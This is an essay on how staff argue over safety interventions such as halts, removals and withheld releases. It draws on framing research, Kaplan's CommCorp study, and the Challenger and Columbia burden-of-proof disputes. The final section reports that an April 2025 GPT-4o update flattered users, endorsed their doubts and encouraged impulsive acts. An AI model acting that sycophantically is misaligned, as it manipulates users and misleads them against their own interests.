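# Framing contests over safety interventions inside organizations

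## What a framing contest is and how one is won

A framing contest is a dispute in which people with different interpretations of a situation each try to get the group to act on theirs. Sociologists used the term for clashes between protest movements and their opponents, and management researchers later applied it to arguments inside companies. Framing contests can arise over almost any decision, and they arise readily over safety interventions, which are actions that interrupt normal business to prevent harm. When a board removes an executive, an engineer asks for a halt, or a company declines to release a finished product, colleagues have to decide whether the act was a necessary precaution, a power grab, a breach of trust or a needless delay. The facts known at the time often fit more than one of these descriptions.

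How people respond to a safety intervention depends on how they interpret it. An engineer who sees a halt as a precaution will usually wait it out, but the same engineer may work around it or appeal to someone more senior if convinced that it is a rival department's maneuver. Scholars disagree about how much framing matters compared with money and formal power, but they have worked out in some detail how framing contests unfold.

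### Frames and their parts

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, trace the idea of a frame to the sociologist Erving Goffman. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), Goffman described frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. Persson (2023), in a Swedish essay with the same title, quotes Goffman's examples of how a first impression of an event can be wrong: what seems to be going on may really be a joke, an accident, a mistake or a deception. Inside an organization, a frame is an interpretation of what is going on, what is at stake and what people should do about it.

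Benford and Snow reviewed the research on protest movements published since the mid-1980s and divided framing into three tasks. In diagnostic framing, activists identify a problem and say who or what is to blame for it. In prognostic framing, they propose a remedy. In motivational framing, they call on people to act.

Diagnosis and remedy matter most for disputes at work, and choosing one tends to narrow the choice of the other. Suppose a safety test comes back late and incomplete. An engineer who blames a faulty instrument will ask to repeat the test. An engineer who blames a manager for hiding bad results may ask for the manager's removal, which will look unreasonable to anyone who blames the instrument. People who agree that a problem exists may still disagree about its cause. In fieldwork that the review summarizes, Benford found that peace groups in the American nuclear disarmament movement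 of the 1980s were bitterly divided over whether to blame the nuclear threat on moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers.

The same fieldwork found that activists whose calls to act stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They recovered by talking about duty, which does not depend on the odds of success.

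Following the sociologist William Gamson, Benford and Snow also treat the frames behind collective action as something people negotiate with one another, not just as individual opinions. A staff member may have a hunch about why the board acted, but the staff's shared frame will come out of meetings, messages and corridor talk.

### Legitimacy

Much of a framing contest is about legitimacy, the shared perception that an action is proper given the group's rules and values. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), the starting point for most research on the subject, defines it as a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs and definitions. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) reports that later scholars have tended to drop the word "desirable" because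 it invites confusion with status and reputation. The narrower definition suits safety interventions better, because hardly anyone finds a halt desirable and staff argue instead about whether the person who called it acted properly.

Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interests, moral legitimacy rests on its approval of the act, and cognitive legitimacy exists when the act makes so much sense to people that they take it for granted. Staff might accept a halt after a failed test because it spares their own project a scandal, because they think it is right, or because their company always stops work when that test fails and they don't think to question it.

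An intervention has the firmest support when stopping is already a habit. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organizations that people accept without thinking from those that people have examined and found proper. They consider the examined kind less secure, because whoever examined it can do so again. Their example is an old food company that shoppers take for granted while government inspectors keep checking it. They add two other states, debated and illegitimate. They write about whole organizations but expect much of the analysis to hold for other things that people judge, and it fits single actions well. People accept without thinking that a pilot works through a checklist before takeoff. When a board removes a chief executive for the first time in the company's history, the decision is debated from the start, whatever the board's reasons.

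Deephouse and colleagues use Hirsch and Andrews's distinction between performance challenges and value challenges. In a performance challenge, critics accept an organization's purpose but complain that it has failed to achieve it. In a value challenge, they dispute the purpose itself. Critics of a halt may likewise object that the safety team ran a poor test, or that no safety team should be able to stop a product at all, and a better test would answer only the first objection.

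Legitimacy exists in people's perceptions. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) describes these perceptions as arising from a mixture of individual and collective judgments. A person's own view of an action can therefore differ from what they suppose everyone else thinks of it.

### The kinds of intervention, and what counts as success

Safety interventions inside organizations mostly take one of four forms.

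- In a removal, a board or a group of senior people takes power away from someone whom they consider it unsafe to leave in charge. The OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 set off a dispute over whether it belonged in this category.
- In a halt, someone stops work that is already under way, or asks others to stop it.
- In a refused release, a developer finishes a product and then holds it back, wholly or in part, because of what users might do with it or what it might do by itself.
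- In a formal objection, an engineer, a reviewer or a committee states through an official channel that work should not go ahead as planned. A request for a delay is the mildest version.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, points to such disputes at Google, over prominent AI ethics researchers; at OpenAI, over governance and safety-related resignations; and at Meta, over controls on the release of its Llama models. It also describes organizational silence, where employees may never raise a concern because they think doing so would be useless or dangerous. Known interventions therefore come from a self-selected group of people who expected to be heard or were willing to speak up anyway.

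An intervention can succeed in three ways, any of which can happen without the others. It may go unreversed, staff may accept it and comply without looking for a way around it, and the organization may deal with the harm. For example, a halt can stand for months while engineers quietly move the work to another team. The whole staff can approve of a decision not to release a product, yet the danger can remain because a competitor sells the same thing.

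Framing directly affects whether an action stands and whether staff accept it. It is less closely connected to the harm, because a frame can be persuasive and wrong. Benford and Snow argue that a frame's "empirical credibility" depends on whether its audience can point to something in the world as evidence for it, even if that evidence is unsound. Their extreme case is the Heaven's Gate group, whose members killed themselves believing that a spacecraft behind a comet would carry them to heaven. Winning a framing contest over a safety risk shows that colleagues found the warning believable, but someone still has to find out whether it was correct.

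### Why these actions invite dispute

Everyone can see the drawbacks of a safety intervention at once, but its benefits may never become visible. Organizations divide limited resources between production and safety, and they tend to favor production when the two goals conflict in the short term. The psychologist James Reason (1990) gave two reasons for this in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*. Money spent on production has fairly certain results, while money spent on safety does not, because chance plays a large part in accidents. Managers also get quick, clear feedback on production, whereas the feedback on safety is "largely negative, intermittent, often deceptive". If an engineer delays a launch by a month and this prevents an accident, managers can see the delay but may never know about the accident it prevented.

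Past experience also tends to count against the person giving the warning. Reason pointed out that very few unsafe acts lead to damage or injury, because in a well-protected system several failures must coincide before harm occurs. Colleagues can therefore truthfully reply that they have done the same thing many times and nothing happened.

Reason described another reply that managers can make. They protect themselves from bad news by blaming a poor safety record on careless operators, then strengthen that position by listing all the safety devices and procedures already in place. Benford and Snow call this kind of reply counterframing, an attempt to "rebut, undermine, or neutralize" another group's account of events. Managers can be entirely sincere in making it, since the devices exist and the list is accurate.

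Reason also argued that the higher someone's position in an organization, the more opportunity they have to create hidden weaknesses in it. If so, an honest diagnosis will often trace problems to senior people, who also have the most say over whether an intervention stands.

Colleagues can rarely check one another's motives, and most people at work have something to gain or lose by most decisions. An executive who votes to remove a rival may be right about the danger and also want the rival's job. A researcher who asks for more testing may be right about the tests and also enjoy having everyone consult them. An ulterior motive is nearly always available as an explanation, so its availability proves little, but people still cite it.

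Staff at AI companies bring ready-made positions to the argument. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates they found was about morality, particularly whether to slow down or speed up AI development. They note that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to familiar frames. If an employee asks for two more weeks for one test, colleagues may take the request as support for slowing down the whole field.

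### Kaplan's study of CommCorp

Sarah Kaplan's *Framing Contests* (2008) is the closest study of how a contest unfolds inside a company, though it is about strategy making, not safety. It follows a manufacturer of communications technology that she calls CommCorp. The company had grown fast and expanded into fiber optics before the telecommunications market collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Budgets shrank, firms across the industry laid people off, and nobody knew whether demand would return.

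Kaplan worked as an ethnographer, watching people do their jobs rather than relying on their later recollections. According to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where she then taught, she spent eight months of 2002 on the study, conducted 80 formal interviews, observed 33 meetings and collected documents. She concentrated on two projects that responded to the crash and traced the key choices people made about each. From what people said and wrote, she worked out how each of them saw the market and which solutions each thought suitable. The crisis made frames easier to observe because CommCorp employees had to argue their assumptions aloud. In calmer periods, people's frames become routine and hard to tell apart from their interests.

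One of the projects was called Last Mile. Hugh, a senior scientist in the research laboratory, proposed that CommCorp respond to the crash by investing aggressively in fiber networks that would reach consumers. His colleagues disagreed. Some thought fiber optics had no future value, others expected demand to stay low, and others thought optical technology, including a system Hugh had prototyped himself, was the wrong solution.

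Kaplan's model begins with frames like these, which people build from their careers, past projects, department and rank, and the habits of their firm and industry. A contest starts only when the frames that bear on a choice conflict. People then begin what the paper calls "highly political framing practices", and the contest moves through fights over data and standing and an effort to realign the frames.

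### The fight over data

People try to win framing contests with evidence. At CommCorp, Hugh gathered data supporting Last Mile and presented them to his colleagues, but doubts remained.

Hugh's frame, his confidence in optical technology, guided which data he collected and how he presented them. Colleagues who didn't share it doubted that the larger picture supported him, or wondered whether something other than fiber would meet the need. More data on fiber could not answer those who asked why the company should be looking at fiber at all. Both sides can keep arguing in good faith for a long time, because people see the findings they went looking for as support for their views.

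### The fight over standing

When evidence does not settle a dispute, people consider who is entitled to be believed. Standing is a person's accepted right to make a given kind of claim, and it comes from expertise, position or track record. Participants in a framing contest try to build their own standing and often to weaken their opponents'.

Because Hugh had built the prototype, he could speak about the technology with authority, but a skeptic could just as easily see him as promoting his own invention. He walked out of one session because he felt unable to counter his opponents' very strong efforts to stop the project.

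In their research on protest movements, Benford and Snow cite a long line of psychological experiments in which speakers who seemed more credible persuaded more people. They describe how peace groups recruited former insiders for this reason, and put forward people such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg at rallies and press conferences. Both had come out of the defense establishment, so no one could easily dismiss them as naive about it. A frame also loses credibility when the people who promote it behave in ways that contradict it. A safety team that waived a test in the spring will have trouble convincing people in the fall that the same test is indispensable.

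### Realignment

Advocates at CommCorp moved the argument through frame realignment, restating a proposal to fit what others already valued or were trying to do. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) described four ways of doing this in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, and Benford and Snow later collected cases of each. The 1986 paper held that people take part in a movement only if there is some alignment of frames, and that achieving it takes continuing interaction.

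- Bridging connects two frames that are compatible but have had nothing to do with each other. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups.
- Amplifying means picking out a value the audience already holds and giving it new force. White separatists in the United States tried to shed the stigma of supremacism by speaking of love, pride and the preservation of heritage, so the technique is plainly open to any cause, whatever its merits.
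- Extending means widening a proposal to take in concerns that matter to the audience but were no part of the original aim. It carries risks, since old supporters may object that the cause has lost its purity or strayed onto someone else's turf.
- Transforming is the most ambitious, because the advocate tries to replace an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective took this on when it set out to overturn myths about rape, and it used FBI statistics and social science research to make its account credible.

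All four depend on knowing the audience. Benford and Snow found that people respond to frames that involve beliefs central to their lives, match their everyday experience and fit the stories already told in their culture. Matching everyday experience is hard for anyone raising a safety concern, because most staff have never seen the accident in question, and those in an organization with a good safety record have had no chance to.

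At CommCorp, Hugh and an associate reworked Last Mile to reduce opposition and gathered a coalition behind the new version. The company approved it, but as a small investment in a single product line and no longer as a major development project. Realignment involves this kind of concession, which affects safety proposals differently. While a smaller investment in fiber still puts some money into fiber, a shortened safety test may miss the fault that prompted someone to ask for it.

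Kaplan found that when realignment fails, people defer the decision, possibly for good. Deferring a spending proposal leaves the money unspent. The effect of deferring a safety intervention depends on what happens if nobody decides. If a launch stays on schedule by default, deferring a decision on an objection allows the launch to go ahead.

### How frames shape interests

Kaplan argues that frames are "an ex ante part of the political process that produces decisions" and do more than justify decisions that the powerful have already made. She is disputing the cynical view that people support whatever serves their interests, the powerful get their way, and frames are justifications produced afterwards. A reader could accept every step of this account and still hold that view.

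Kaplan's argument depends on each person having several interests. People at CommCorp wanted to keep their jobs, win promotions, be recognized as experts, have the respect of their peers and work on "cool projects", and many wanted their own team or department to do well. These interests can conflict, and only some of them matter in any one decision, so people need a view of which ones a situation affects before they can pursue them. A manager who believes that the fiber market is finished will see Last Mile as a drain on a shrinking budget. If the manager comes to believe that demand will return, the same project looks like a career opportunity. The manager still has the same interests but now sees the project as a way to serve them. When enough people shift in this way, new coalitions form, and in Kaplan's account power comes out of that process rather than being something people simply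 have beforehand. Uncertainty creates more opportunity for such shifts because it weakens the claims of those who were in charge when things were predictable.

In Kaplan's account, people cannot adopt frames at will. Frames limited what Hugh could see and say as much as they helped him, and he needed a colleague's help to recast the project. Framing therefore differs from spin, in which the speaker believes one thing and says another.

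The evidence for her claim is suggestive. Hugh was a scientist who did not control the company's budget, and it is hard to explain by rank alone how he won an investment during a wave of layoffs. But Last Mile shrank at the same time as its framing improved. We can't tell from the outcome whether its opponents came to see their interests differently or kept their views and stopped resisting because the project now cost so little.

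### How far the model carries over to safety disputes

Kaplan studied one firm during an extreme period, and she acknowledges that her findings are specific to that setting. The decisions she traced were about investments, not preventing accidents. She also limited her conclusions to companies that make decisions fairly democratically. In a firm where the chief executive simply gives orders, a contest among the staff may have little effect on the outcome.

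Safety disputes differ from the CommCorp case in several ways. CommCorp could expect to learn eventually, even if it took years, whether its decision on fiber had been a good one, but a successful halt leaves no outcome to check. Removing a leader also means accusing someone of being unfit to lead, while proposing an investment involves no such accusation. Kaplan thinks that framing contests are healthy, since people cannot realign their frames until they have explored what divides them. She advises managers to spread the exploration over many meetings, with time for new data in between, but an engineer who objects on the eve of a launch has only one meeting.

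Explanations of who wins can also be circular. Kaplan concludes that the most skillful framers shaped the frame that prevailed. Benford and Snow concede that research on framing contests has said little about who wins beyond implying that the winners had the most resonant frames, which is close to a tautology. Explaining a win by skill has the same problem unless an observer can judge skill before the result is known. The model describes the moves people make, and roughly their order, better than it predicts the outcome.

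### An invented example

Suppose a company plans a March 1 release of an AI system that checks prescriptions for hospital pharmacies. In mid-February, the head of testing reports that the system misread the dosage unit in 9 of 4,000 trial prescriptions and proposes a three-week delay.

The product manager replies that a pharmacist reviews every prescription anyway and that the old software made more mistakes. The head of testing tests the software on another 2,000 prescriptions, finds 5 more errors and returns with a longer report. Both have their numbers right, but the product manager reads the new figures as confirmation that the problem is rare.

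The discussion turns to the head of testing. A sales director recalls that the head of testing also asked for a delay before each of the last two releases and has never worked in a pharmacy. At the next meeting, the head of testing brings in a hospital pharmacist, who explains that the second check takes about four seconds on a busy night shift.

That gets attention but no agreement, so the head of testing restates the proposal. The legal department is worried about an error-reporting clause in the hospital contracts, and the head of testing shows that the delay would address this too (bridging). The company has always told customers that its products let pharmacists trust what is on the screen, and the head of testing reminds the slogan's writers of that promise (amplifying). The delay could also leave time for a label-printing feature that the sales team has wanted since the fall (extending).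 Finally, the head of testing asks everyone to think of March 1 as the day the company starts to answer for its mistakes, rather than the day the product is finished (transforming).

If this works, the legal and sales departments come to agree, and the company delays the release by ten days and fixes the unit error. If it does not, the managers agree that the question is serious and put it on the agenda for the following week, which begins on March 2. No one has rejected the delay, but by then the system is running in the hospitals.

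## Who has to prove what: objections before a launch

Disputes over stopping often end with the evidence still unsettled, and the outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which is the rule, stated or not, about which side must produce evidence and what happens if it cannot. Before a launch, the people who want to go ahead may have to show that it is safe, so that doubt means waiting, or the people who want to stop may have to show that it is dangerous, so that doubt means launching. Organizations that run hazardous technology usually profess the first rule, which is stricter, but they can drift into the second during a single meeting without anyone proposing a change.

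The best-documented example is a telephone conference on January 27, 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The participants later testified about it at length, and the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reprints much of what they said.

### The forecast

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. At ignition the joint flexed, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Commission that using a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

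The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. Thiokol had calculated an O-ring temperature of 53°F for the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985. On that flight, hot gas escaped past the primary ring in two joints (engineers call this blow-by) and blackened the grease behind it.

When Thiokol's engineers heard the forecast, they arranged a call for 5:45 p.m. Eastern time with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought after the call that Thiokol wanted a delay, and he suggested alerting more senior officials. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to pass the matter up.

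### The engineers' recommendation and NASA's replies

A larger group joined a second call at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol had faxed its charts, some handwritten, and the engineers who had made them presented them. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary ring, and that by the time it failed to seal, the joint might have opened too far for the backup ring to work.

Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness" compared with past flights. Another participant pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more of it, as he had seen when he inspected the hardware. Asked again for data, he said he had no more, and that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get measurements of how the rubber behaved.

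Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he later explained that he meant Thiokol's reading of the data. He added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. That objection was therefore enough to stop the flight until Thiokol withdrew it.

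Mulloy disputed the reasoning. He said NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. With a 53-degree limit, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. He could not recall exactly when he had said this and doubted that Utah heard it. The engineers saw the decision as whether to fly the next morning, but Mulloy's remark treated it as whether to adopt a rule that could ground the shuttle for the rest of the winter, which seemed to need much stronger evidence.

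### The caucus and the reversal

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Witnesses disagreed about why. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had "directed" the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break itself.

The discussion was meant to take five minutes but lasted about thirty. Boisjoly recalled that Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, opened by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

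At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out Thiokol's new position. The company was still concerned about the cold but considered the data inconclusive. It said the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and if that ring failed to seal, the backup would be in position. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke.

McDonald kept arguing at the launch site. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified temperature range, which he believed began at 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading asinine because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold.

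Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the level above the Marshall project, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings because he considered the issue resolved at his level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later.

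### A burden that no one could have met

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night the roles had switched. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said. The company could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He did not notice the change until several days later.

Boisjoly agreed that he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have found it, since five of the joints held. A "proof" that cold O-rings fail would have been wrong about most of the O-rings on Challenger. An engineer could show that cold made failure more likely, but not that a seal would fail the next morning.

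Some participants did not agree that the burden of proof had moved. Boisjoly, writing with a philosopher and two engineering students (Robison et al. 2002), quotes Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. He and his coauthors also quote Hardy, who said that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. They reply that the risk had plainly risen, if only because the boosters would fire below what they take to be the certified limit of 40°F. They infer that NASA's managers must have presumed the flight would succeed unless someone showed it would fail. Lund's testimony supports this inference, and he had no obvious reason to admit to a mistake he hadn't made.

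Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter, had a similar experience the next morning. It worried that ice on the launch pad might break loose and strike the vehicle, and its representative told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. That statement is a refusal in a review where contractors must prove safety, but Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, did not take it as a "no-go." The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it also concluded that NASA had appeared to require the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

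### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the case, and her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the most influential account of it. She concluded that managers had followed rules and habits that had come to accommodate a dangerous flaw, and rejected the popular story that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

She called this process the normalization of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, attributes it to social, cultural, organizational, political and economic conditions that obscured and undermined safety concerns. With the O-rings, it happened through a series of small steps that looked reasonable. The design called for no erosion, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers blamed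 a defect in the putty and fixed it, and the figure became part of what they called their experience base. They then treated any lesser damage on later flights as familiar. Each time something new appeared, they looked for the cause, made a correction and flew again.

In July 1985 NASA imposed a constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich testified that the booster project had stopped counting erosion as an anomaly, so no one wrote the reports that would have brought it to his office. By January 1986, an engineer who objected to O-ring damage was challenging something NASA had already accepted many times.

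Vaughan also describes an engineering culture at NASA that prized measurement, where colleagues tended to discount a worry without numbers as a feeling. Boisjoly's photographs and his knowledge of the hardware were evidence, but they were not numerical. Vaughan argued that Thiokol's engineers shared this standard. Boisjoly's testimony is consistent with that argument, since he said he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's views and then decide.

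The managers applied the standard unevenly. Thiokol's engineers had to quantify a failure in a real flight, but Mulloy supported launching partly with two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. When astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, asked whether those tests had used an actual joint, he said they had used a scaled test device.

### Pressure from the customer

The Commission put more weight on pressure. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer." *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's emphasis on poor communication and management has dominated discussion of the accident.

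The sequence of events supports this reading. Thiokol had no new flight data when it changed its mind, but it had a displeased customer on the call, and Boisjoly felt his managers were under great pressure. The evidence about motives is weaker. Mason said Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund did not describe a threat, but said Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

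Pressure and an altered burden of proof can easily work together. A contractor that wants to please a customer needs a respectable reason to change its advice, and "the data are inconclusive" is one only if flights go ahead when the data are inconclusive. If that explanation is right, managers with no interest in the schedule would have been less likely to accept the reason. Vaughan's account instead implies that replacing the managers would have changed little, because their successors would have inherited the same accepted risks and the same idea of good evidence.

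### Tufte's charge and the engineers' reply

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997) he wrote that, whatever the cultural causes, the accident's "clear proximate cause" was that no one had properly assessed the link between cool temperatures and O-ring damage on earlier flights.

Tufte pointed out that none of the 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight. The engineers discussed the blow-by at 53°F and at 75°F, and with only those two flights to compare, the warm one seemed to refute the link between cold and damage. They left out the flights without damage, most of which had launched in warm weather. Tufte drew the missing chart, a scatterplot with a damage score for each flight, and claimed that no one who saw it would have dared to launch. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses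 the teleconference to warn students about judging a trend from only part of the data.

Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. They had tried to get the temperatures for all the earlier launches but did not have the full set. The chart's horizontal axis also mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures. Its vertical axis combines erosion, heating and blow-by into one damage score, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The engineers' main evidence was the color and extent of the soot. On the 53-degree flight it was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while on the 75-degree flight it was light gray and covered 30 to 40 degrees.

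The reply makes a better case for the engineers' competence than for their charts. The engineers' evidence was mixed. In a bench test, Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then drawn the plates apart. The ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F, which suggested a severe danger. But four full-size motors had held when fired on the ground at 47°F to 50°F, under greater stress than in flight. A plot of all the flights would have refuted the argument based on the 75-degree launch, so Tufte was right that it could have helped. But he gives no reason to think that managers who wanted proof of failure would have accepted a trend that stopped at 53°F as proof of what would happen at 26°F.

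### The same estimate under two rules

Statisticians later calculated the kind of number NASA had asked Boisjoly for. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 flights before the accident. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure in the booster joints at 31°F, the temperature at launch. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2 percent.

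Suppose managers had known of this 13 percent estimate that night. A manager who would stop the launch only if danger were proven might require a risk above 50 percent, and so would let the shuttle fly. A manager who would launch only if safety were proven might require a risk below 1 percent, and so would keep it on the ground. They would disagree despite accepting the same facts. With these thresholds, any estimate between 1 and 50 percent produces the same disagreement, so a more precise measurement would rarely end it.

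Each rule leads to the same decision on a mild morning as on the cold one. At the mild morning's 2 percent risk, the manager who wants proof of danger still launches and the manager who wants proof of safety still refuses, even though the risk is more than four-fifths lower than on the cold morning.

The estimate was far from firm. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 review of shuttle safety, worked through a similar calculation only as an illustration, breaking the accident into a chain of events and multiplying their probabilities.

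1. Hot gas erodes the primary ring. The flight data gave a formula in which the log-odds of erosion in a given joint are 8.3 − 0.17*t*, where *t* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 31°F this works out to a probability of 0.95.
2. Gas blows past the eroded ring, with probability 0.292.
3. The gas erodes the backup ring, with probability 0.286. This figure came from only two cases in seven.
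4. The eroded backup ring fails. No backup ring had ever failed in flight, so the data could not supply a figure, and the appendix left it as an unknown, *A*.

The chance of failure in one joint is therefore 0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × *A*, or about 0.079*A*, where *A* is the chance that the backup would fail when needed. The boosters had six such joints, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079*A*)⁶. If *A* is 0.25, that chance is about 11 percent, and the appendix gives a 90 percent interval of roughly 1 to 12 percent. At 60°F, the same formula gives about 1.6 percent. Cold clearly raises the risk, but the size of the increase depends heavily on *A*. Boisjoly could not quantify the increase on the night, and two years later the statisticians still had to assume a value for *A*.

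### Comparing the expected loss with the cost of delay

People deciding whether to launch do not need proof of either safety or danger if they compare what they could lose by launching with what they could lose by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when the reduction in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, is greater than the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose NASA valued the loss of a crew and an orbiter at $3 billion, and waiting for a warmer day cost $5 million. These amounts are invented but plausible. By Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's estimate, waiting would have lowered the risk by 11 percentage points, which is worth $330 million, far more than the delay would have cost. Even a one-point reduction would have been worth $30 million. On these amounts, NASA should have waited for any reduction greater than about a sixth of a percentage point, so it hardly matters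 that no one could say whether the risk was 1 percent or 12.

Mulloy was concerned that a 53-degree limit could ground the shuttle until April, which would have been far more disruptive than postponing one launch. But no one had to settle the winter's policy that night. On the first call, Thiokol had favored waiting until noon or the afternoon, and NASA could have done that and argued about the limit later.

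*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, an essay by a risk analyst who studied the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA after the accident, offers a framework for choosing warning thresholds. A low threshold causes false alarms and a high one misses real dangers, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The method's weak points are that people have to put a price on seven lives and choose which alternatives to compare with launching. A manager who compares launching with a winter's delay will reach a different answer from one who compares it with an afternoon's delay. People can still contest the framing through the assumptions they put into the calculation, but they at least have to write those assumptions down.

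### Columbia

Seventeen years later, different managers at NASA faced a similar objection that was even easier to answer. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

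The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced three separate requests for images, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the images, found no one who would claim it, and ended the effort. The engineers assessing the strike needed images to judge the damage, but managers wanted them to establish the damage before agreeing that images were needed. The Board concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven crew members.

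The space shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to strike the orbiter, but foam had hit it on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter to deal with between missions. When a large piece came off during a launch in October 2002, the program assigned someone to study it but did not declare an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem before flying again. During Columbia's flight, managers again discussed the foam strike mainly as a possible cause of repairs and delays after landing.

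This fits Vaughan's pattern, and it is evidence against explaining Challenger by the failings of a few managers under pressure. NASA was also under pressure in 2003, to meet a deadline for building the space station. But asking for photographs would not have delayed a launch or annoyed a customer, and managers still expected the engineers to justify the request.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI faced a choice with a similar structure, over a product it could take back. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

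OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a fuller account. Before a release, the company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and trials in which a small number of users tried the new version. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company called "vibe checks." A failed safety test could stop a launch, but OpenAI had used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it had no release test for sycophancy.

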